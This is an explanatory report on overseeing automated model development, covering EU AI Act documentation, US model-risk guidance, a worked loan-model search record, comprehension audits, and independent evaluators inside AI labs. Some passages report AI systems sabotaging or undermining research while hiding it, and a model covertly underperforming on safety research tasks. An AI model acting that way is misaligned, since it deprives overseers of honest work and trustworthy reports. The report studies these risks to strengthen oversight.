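The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), places many of its duties on the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses. A bank that builds its own loan model is therefore a provider and has to write technical documentation for the model.

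Annex IV of the EU AI Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", which includes assumptions about the people the system will assess. It must state what the system is designed to optimize and explain why the performance measures are appropriate. It must also describe the steps of development, any tools or pretrained systems from other companies, the computing resources, and how it selected and cleaned the data. The responsible people must date and sign the test reports.

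A bank that uses a commercial AutoML program may not know enough about it to write all this. The Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that breaching this duty can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A bank that used AutoGluon would therefore have to rely on AutoGluon's public code and manuals.

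Annex XI similarly requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document their key design choices with the rationale and assumptions, along with the computation and time that training took. For models that pose a "systemic risk", they must also describe their evaluations and any adversarial testing or fine-tuning. A developer that lets an agent carry out the later stages of a model's training, as OpenAI did with Luna, would still have to document the reasons for the key choices. The European Commission explains that developers provide this documentation to its AI Office and to national authorities on request, but do not have to publish it.

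The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Documentation of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

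The amendment did not change the contents of either annex, but it lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

A loan model already in use on 2 December 2027 stays outside these duties until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new search would count. If the bank retrained the same boosted trees on newer loans, the design would arguably be the same. If it reran the whole search and the program switched to a neural network, the bank would struggle to argue that the change was insignificant.

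### Oversight of a system in use

Article 14 of the Act, titled "Human oversight", covers only part of what this report means by the term. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, override it and stop it.

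Under this article, a loan officer should be able to overrule the model when it refuses an applicant who left the mortgage question blank. But the article does not require anyone to follow the search that produced the model, or to be able to stop it if it goes wrong. That search is part of development, for which the annexes require a written account but not supervision.

The two kinds of duty overlap in one place, because the provider must assess before release which oversight measures the system will need, and Annex IV requires it to document that assessment. However, the technical documentation is meant for authorities and certification bodies. If the bank had bought its loan model from another company, its staff would not automatically receive the record of whether the search had tried another way of handling blanks.

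Article 14 also does not specify well how much overseers must understand, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They propose that independent auditors test whether developers understand their own work.

### US guidance on model risk

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the risk of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the guidance led banks to spend heavily on regular validation, documentation standards and special organizational structures. The OCC and the industry came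 to think that the guidance was working more like a set of fixed requirements than intended, especially at small banks.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The table compares the two versions, using the new text and comparisons by IBM and the consulting firm Management Solutions (2026).

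| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervised, whatever their size | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Force | Often prescriptive about validation and documentation | No enforceable standards |
| Models from vendors | Detailed advice on selecting, validating, customizing and monitoring them | General advice to understand their design, data and performance |

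The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The agencies recommend something close to what Annex IV requires. Validation includes assessing and documenting assumptions, qualitative judgments, data selection and key modeling choices. The agencies also want "effective challenge", in which experts examine the model critically and get it changed if necessary. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing for others to act on their findings. The section on documentation is only two sentences long and does not list what a record should contain.

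The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still applies to other AI models. A boosted-tree loan model tuned by an ordinary search program is therefore in scope. If an agent wrote and tuned the model, the finished model still appears to be in scope, but the agent does not. The bank has to work out for itself how to control the agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized this gap.

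The OCC has since partly filled this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, named after the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. It focuses mainly on generative and agentic systems, including those that banks use for credit decisions. It suggests that examiners judge risk by the possible consequences, how much authority the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee the system, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. By that standard, an agent that can only tune a loan model on a copy of the data is less risky than one that can also put the model into use.

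This framework is not binding on banks either. It sets no supervisory expectations for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

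### A record of 500 trials

Suppose the bank's loan model came from a search of 500 trials. The table uses invented entries to show what an adequate record might contain. The last column gives the closest requirement in Annex IV.

| Part of the record | Example | Annex IV |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and score | Predict which borrowers will fall 60 days behind within 18 months. The score is AUC, because the bank ranks applicants before it sets a refusal threshold. | Points 2(b) and 4 |
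| Search space | Logistic regression or boosted trees, with the range for each setting and the reason for it. Three treatments of blank mortgage entries: code them as −1, leave them empty, or fill in the average for similar borrowers. Address column removed. | Point 2(b) |
| Data splits | Training loans from 2019–2022, 60,000 validation loans from 2023 and 60,000 test loans from 2024. Test loans used once. | Points 2(d) and 2(g) |
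| Method and budget | TPE, with the program's version and random seed. 500 trials, 60 hours on one machine. | Points 2(a) and 2(c) |
| Winner | Boosted trees with blanks coded as −1. Validation AUC 0.7624, test AUC 0.757. | Point 2(g) |
| Rejected candidates | Settings and scores of all the other trials, including 23 that crashed. Best logistic regression: 0.7480. Best boosted trees with blanks filled in: 0.7621. | No explicit requirement |
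| Approval | Names of the analyst who set up the search, the reviewer who challenged it and the manager who approved the model, with dates and what each of them checked. | Point 2(g), for test reports only |

A search program can save most of the middle rows automatically. People have to write down why they chose the score, the search space and the splits, preferably before the search starts, because a reason written afterward may just justify whatever won.

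Annex IV doesn't explicitly require providers to document the rejected candidates, though it does require them to describe trade-offs they made to comply with the Act. US supervisors mention comparing alternative methods as one form of testing. Records of the rejected candidates are worth keeping because they show how well the score justifies the choice of model.

The standard error of one AUC measured on these 60,000 loans, 8% of which defaulted, is about 0.004. Two models tested on the same loans tend to benefit from the same luck, so the standard error of the difference between them is smaller. If $s$ is the standard error of each AUC and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, it is

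$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

For two similar boosted-tree models with a correlation of 0.95, this gives a standard error of about 0.0013. The winner's lead over the best model with blanks filled in was only 0.0003, which could easily be chance. Its lead over the best logistic regression was 0.0144, which would be more than five times the standard error even if the correlation between those two models were only 0.8.

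### Is "it scored best" a reason?

A developer could argue that the score is reason enough. The bank has to explain what it optimized and why the measure suits the purpose. Once it has justified the AUC and the search space, the winning configuration follows from them. US supervisors also accept that comparing a model with other models can be more practical than evaluating its theory, and a search of 500 trials makes many such comparisons. Choices made by hand often have no better basis than the search results, as when an analyst sets the learning rate to 0.02 because it worked last time.

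The opposing argument relies on the wording of Annex IV, which lists the rationale for design choices separately from the optimization target and the choice of measure. If a good score were always a sufficient rationale, the separate requirement would add nothing. The provider must also state its assumptions, which a score does not reveal. For example, coding blanks as −1 works only while a blank means what it did in the old loans. If the bank made the mortgage question optional, many reliable borrowers might skip it, and the model would treat them as risky. The validation score would not reflect this change because it was computed on loans from 2023.

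The stricter reading fits the EU text better, while the US guidance leaves more room for the lenient one. No regulator appears to have settled the question. The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including the documentation duty, and these could clarify what a "rationale" must contain when software made the choice.

In the meantime, the bank could treat each choice according to what the record supports. The exact learning rate is probably not a key design choice, so the log of trials should be enough. The score is a good reason to prefer boosted trees to logistic regression on accuracy, but the bank should also explain why the gain justifies a model that is harder to understand. Tools that rank settings by importance could help it identify other choices that need an explanation.

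Filling in the blanks worked about as well as coding them as −1, so the score is not a good reason to choose −1. Because that choice can decide whether an applicant gets a loan, the bank would need evidence that people who leave the question blank really are riskier. Without that evidence, it could fill in the blanks with no measurable loss of accuracy, and the model could no longer penalize an applicant just for leaving the question unanswered.

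## Can human oversight keep up when AI systems develop models?

A bank can ask a few analysts to review everything a search program did to one loan model. An AI company may have hundreds of agents writing code and running experiments at once, and their mistakes can end up in a model that millions of people use. Whether people can oversee this work depends on how much checking it needs and how much checking they do.

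### Demand, capacity and the gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the oversight a process needs (the oversight demand) minus the oversight it gets. Oversight capacity is the amount people could provide with their expertise, time and tools. They may provide less if a company neglects checking or decides that it costs too much.

Chan and colleagues don't put numbers on these quantities, but an invented software team shows how they interact:

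| Per week | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code | 100 | 400 |
| Changes that need careful human review (demand) | 50 | 160 |
| Changes people have time to review (capacity) | 60 | 120 |
| Changes people do review | 40 | 80 |
| Gap | 10 | 80 |

The agents in this example are more reliable than people, since 40% of their changes need careful review, compared with 50% of people's changes. They also free enough time for people to review twice as much. But because the number of changes has quadrupled, the gap between how many need review and how many people can review still grows eightfold. It would close if only a fifth of the agents' changes needed review.

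Automation could narrow the gap in other ways. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor an agent continuously, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with a human researcher. AI tools might also do some of the checking better than people, or at lower cost.

But researchers may spend the time they save on building stronger models instead of checking the work. Results may become harder to follow, for instance because they use new mathematics. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to notice errors, and those who stay may lose their detailed knowledge of the code. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, because the next model could be a bigger jump than the last. In the extreme case, a handful of people with few checks on them would decide whether to build dangerous systems.

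### What could be measured

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to find out which of these effects are happening. Seven of them bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight tests | How often its checks catch an AI system told to sabotage research | A test setting may differ from real work |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as starting a large training run | Staff may understate AI's role |
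| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, experiments and reviewing AI output | Time spent is not the same as attention |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, by how closely people reviewed it | Some defects surface late or never |
| Subversion incidents | Real cases of AI systems undermining research | The systems may hide what they do |
| Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Hiring also depends on money and strategy |
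| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Actual practice may be looser than the list |

The other seven mostly track how far automation has gone or how fast AI is improving. One of them is the share of research spending that goes to computing.

Only the retrospectives measure the gap directly. Suppose a company later finds defects in 2% of the AI-written changes that a person reviewed closely and in 5% of those that nobody read. If the 2% rises to 4% under the same kind of review, the agents' work now needs more oversight. If both rates stay the same but the overall rate climbs, people are reviewing a smaller share of the work.

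Many of the metrics reveal a problem only after it has happened, when flawed code may already have shaped a trained model. The companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and could understate their automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organizations check the figures.

### How much of the work AI does

AI now writes most new code at three leading companies. Bodkin and colleagues cite figures of 75% for Google, where engineers approve the code, and 80% for OpenAI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that more than 80% of the lines added to the company's production code in May 2026 could be traced to Claude, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code.

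The share of lines Claude wrote doesn't show who made the decisions. An engineer might specify every function and leave only the typing to Claude, or describe a goal in one sentence. In a study of Claude Code users in general, Anthropic found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Anthropic later published a measure that addresses this question more directly. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) through levels at which AI assists, collaborates and leads, up to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). Bodkin and colleagues report that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, and that more than 90% was at "AI collaborates" or higher. "Leads" means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person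 supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person doesn't have to understand the result. Work could count as "led" by Claude whether a manager studies it for a day or approves it unread.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. The share led by Claude was under 1% in February. Rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise, but an outside check would be useful because two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

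According to the report, a monitoring program at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of the most urgent, or roughly one in 2,000. This could be enough if the program reliably picks the right 50, but the figures don't show whether it does.

Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude, or take over from it, less and less often. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by Claude, rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May. These trends suggest that each piece of work needs less oversight. But staff would also make fewer corrections if they had stopped looking closely, so a falling correction rate isn't enough to show that the work needs less oversight.

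In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but also that human review has become a bottleneck.

### Does using AI reduce understanding?

Some researchers say they are losing touch with their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

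*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives firmer evidence from an experiment that randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. According to Bodkin and colleagues, those with AI help ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and were not significantly faster on average. Because assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to reflect weaker developers choosing to use AI.

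The skills that suffered are the ones a reviewer needs. However, the developers in the experiment were learning something new, whereas a senior researcher who hands over familiar work already knows it. That researcher could forget it or fall behind as agents change the code, but the experiment didn't test either possibility. New staff who learn a company's systems mainly through agents are more like the developers in the experiment.

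### Code review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects, because companies don't publish such data about their own staff. They compared activity in 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations in early 2024 with activity from October 2025 to June 2026. In these projects, a developer proposes a change, and others can review it and comment on particular lines before it is merged.

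Median output among regular contributors rose from about 6,300 lines of code per quarter to 17,700. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of proposed changes carried some trace of AI, such as a label that a coding tool adds automatically. Many tools leave no trace, so the true share of changes made with AI is higher.

| Kind of change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
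|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Trace of AI | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

People still review about the same share of ordinary changes as in 2024, but they leave less than half as many comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers are paying less attention.

Larger changes explain most of the decline. The underlying figures imply that the average reviewed change with no trace of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments on it fell from 1.4 to 1.1. If the extra lines are as likely to contain problems as the rest, reviewers are missing more. If many are routine or come from automatically generated files, which the study also counts, the drop in attention is smaller than it looks. Automated reviewers may also have pointed out small problems that people used to comment on.

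The other differences in the table are less reliable than they seem. The lower review rate for changes with a trace of AI disappears when the average gives more weight to projects with more core contributors. There are only 42 very high-volume accounts, and the researchers identified them by output, not by AI use. In projects active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, so much of the fall to 20% is due to newer projects.

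The number of comments also doesn't measure what a reviewer understood, since someone may study a change for an hour and leave no comments. Leading AI companies work on private code under different incentives, so the trends there could be better or worse.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test: asking people to explain what they built. In a comprehension audit, independent experts question the team responsible for a "contribution", such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment. The contribution may be the product of hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

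1. The auditors learn the company's systems over an extended period and follow its research as it happens.
2. They choose a contribution at random, because it matters a great deal, or because something suggests that nobody looked at it closely. A sudden rise in the amount of code would be one such sign.
3. They study the code, experiments and records without telling the team. If they find good evidence of understanding, they can drop the audit and explain why in writing, unless they had picked the contribution at random.
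4. They call a meeting at short notice, so that people have little time to cram. The company proposes who attends, and the auditors can require others who did important parts of the work.
5. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or to produce answers.
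6. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can ask for corrections and appeal to a review board.

No single person has to know everything, but for each important aspect someone must be able to answer. The depth required depends on the subject:

| Subject | Required understanding |
|---|---|
| Design, behavior of the code, how the work proceeded | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity and evidence of care |
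| Why the trained network behaves as it does | No more than the field as a whole has |

A single critical gap counts as a failure. The team must stop developing the contribution, and the company can't release any system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team shows that it has closed the gap. An executive becomes responsible for meeting a deadline. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The company is not allowed to punish individuals, partly so that people have less reason to bluff.

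Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented team whose program tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early, the team leader answers that the program excludes it. But the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could select a failed run based on scores for tests that were never run. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit. A person had reviewed every change that led to the fault, which resembles a badly filled missing value in a table of loan data.

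In a second invented case, an engineer sees an odd result, repeats the test under different conditions and reports only the second result. He can't justify discarding the first, but he passes the audit because he understands what he did and what remains unexplained. The audit tests comprehension, not the quality of the science. A team could pass after choosing a model that had scored well by luck, as long as they understood how they had chosen it.

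### How many audits are enough?

If auditors pick contributions at random, their chance of finding at least one failure follows the same formula as random search's chance of finding a good configuration. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but at a 5% failure rate the same chance requires 90 audits. Passing all 17 audits therefore gives only limited reassurance, because a company where 16% of contributions would fail still has about a 5% chance of passing them all.

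For a first trial, Bodkin and colleagues suggest 22 audits over about three months, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 10%. They estimate that the trial would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the company 150, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access.

For a company with thousands of employees, 150 hours is trivial. The changes the audits are meant to bring about would be a larger burden, because researchers would have to spend time understanding work they might otherwise just accept, and a failed audit could delay a release while competitors carry on. The trial would include no binding restrictions, so it would not measure the effect of such delays. No company has yet tried the audits, and nobody knows whether different auditors would give the same grades.

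### Did anyone understand the old models?

A skeptic could say that the audits require explanations that never existed, even for models developed by hand. Developers often chose settings only because they gave a good result, and nobody could say what most of a network's parameters did.

The audit largely avoids this objection because it doesn't require anyone to explain the network's inner workings. A team wouldn't have to show why a learning rate of 0.0005 beats 0.005, but it would have to know which values the search tried, what the score measured and what happened to failed runs. Careful teams could always answer such questions about models they tuned by hand. But because the audit doesn't cover the network's inner workings, a team could pass with full marks and still release a network that has learned something harmful, so audits can't replace tests of the model itself.

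### Could AI do the reviewing?

Another objection is that human understanding may be the wrong thing to protect. Programmers rarely read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, because they trust the compiler. Chan and colleagues cite compilers as an example of automation that lets people build more complex software and still mostly get what they intended. Perhaps reading an agent's code will come to seem just as unnecessary.

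Some evidence suggests that AI review helps. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. That is a substantial gain, since engineers had missed all of them. But because the test included only bugs that engineers had missed, it doesn't show whether the reviewer would catch the ones people normally find. Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms.

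The comparison with compilers also has a weak point. A compiler follows a precise specification, and engineers have tested the common ones for decades, whereas an agent has to interpret a vague request. The reviewer therefore also has to notice when the agent has solved the wrong problem. Companies also can't assume that a model will do its best on every task. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that one of the company's models did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

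Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an aid, but not as a substitute for human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. That is a reasonable default for code that affects how a company trains or checks its models, but harder to defend for every script. With only a few audits per month, auditors would have to concentrate on important work anyway. AI review and comprehension audits can also support each other. A good AI summary may help a researcher understand 10,000 lines of code, and an audit would show whether the researcher understood them.

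The objection about independence is harder to answer. Few organizations have the expertise to audit a leading AI company, and those that do have few potential clients. An auditor who halts a release may not be hired again. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be a law that prevents companies from choosing their own auditors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors would need to work inside a company for months, and both Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow something similar in late 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organizations about the same access to processes, systems and data as its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of work that Claude leads. According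 to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

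METR's first results from Anthropic show what such access adds and what its limits are. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR staff did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

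METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If these estimates are roughly right, the work that needs oversight is growing quickly, partly because of the automation that people are trying to oversee.

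Inside access also revealed how uncertain the company was. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version, read by METR, that gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. Anthropic's safety policy has used a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

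The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of what it means.

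Evaluators with this much access could also question staff about what their agents had built. Neither company's commitments included a test of human understanding when Bodkin and colleagues reviewed them.
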